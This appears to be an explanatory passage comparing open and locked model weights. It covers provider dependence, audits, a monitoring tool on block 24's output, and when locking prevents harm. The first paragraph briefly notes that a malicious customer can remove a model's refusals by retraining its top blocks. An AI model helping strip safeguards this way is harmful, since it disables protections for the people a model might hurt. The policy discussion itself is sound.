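One argument for open weights is that they make users less dependent on the provider. A hospital can keep patient records and the model on its own machines, and no provider can switch the model off by refusing a renewal. Outsiders can examine the weights and repeat published experiments, and an auditor can compare a tuned model with its base without asking the provider for access. Microsoft and NVIDIA argue in their joint paper that a system's risk depends on how people use it and which safeguards surround it, as well as on its openness. Enforcing the freeze on everyone may also prevent little harm, since a malicious customer can remove refusals from some models by training only the top few blocks.

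Locked weights let a provider enforce protections that users of open weights can delete, such as the monitoring tool that reads the output of block 24. Freezing the lower 24 blocks keeps the monitor's scores the same, but only approved software ensures that it runs. The customer can still keep its data on its own machines, which is why NVIDIA promotes this arrangement to companies with sensitive records. The provider can also withdraw a version with a serious flaw and approve a separate program for outside researchers who need to change the frozen blocks. Some customers, such as a government that wants a proprietary model on domestic machines, may have no access without locked weights.

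Both arguments depend on which open models are available. If an equally capable one exists, a customer who wants to change the lower blocks can use it instead, and the provider's lock mainly protects its own commercial interests. If the locked model can do dangerous things that no open model can, the lock may prevent real harm for as long as it holds. A provider that is unsure can start with locked weights and publish them later, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.
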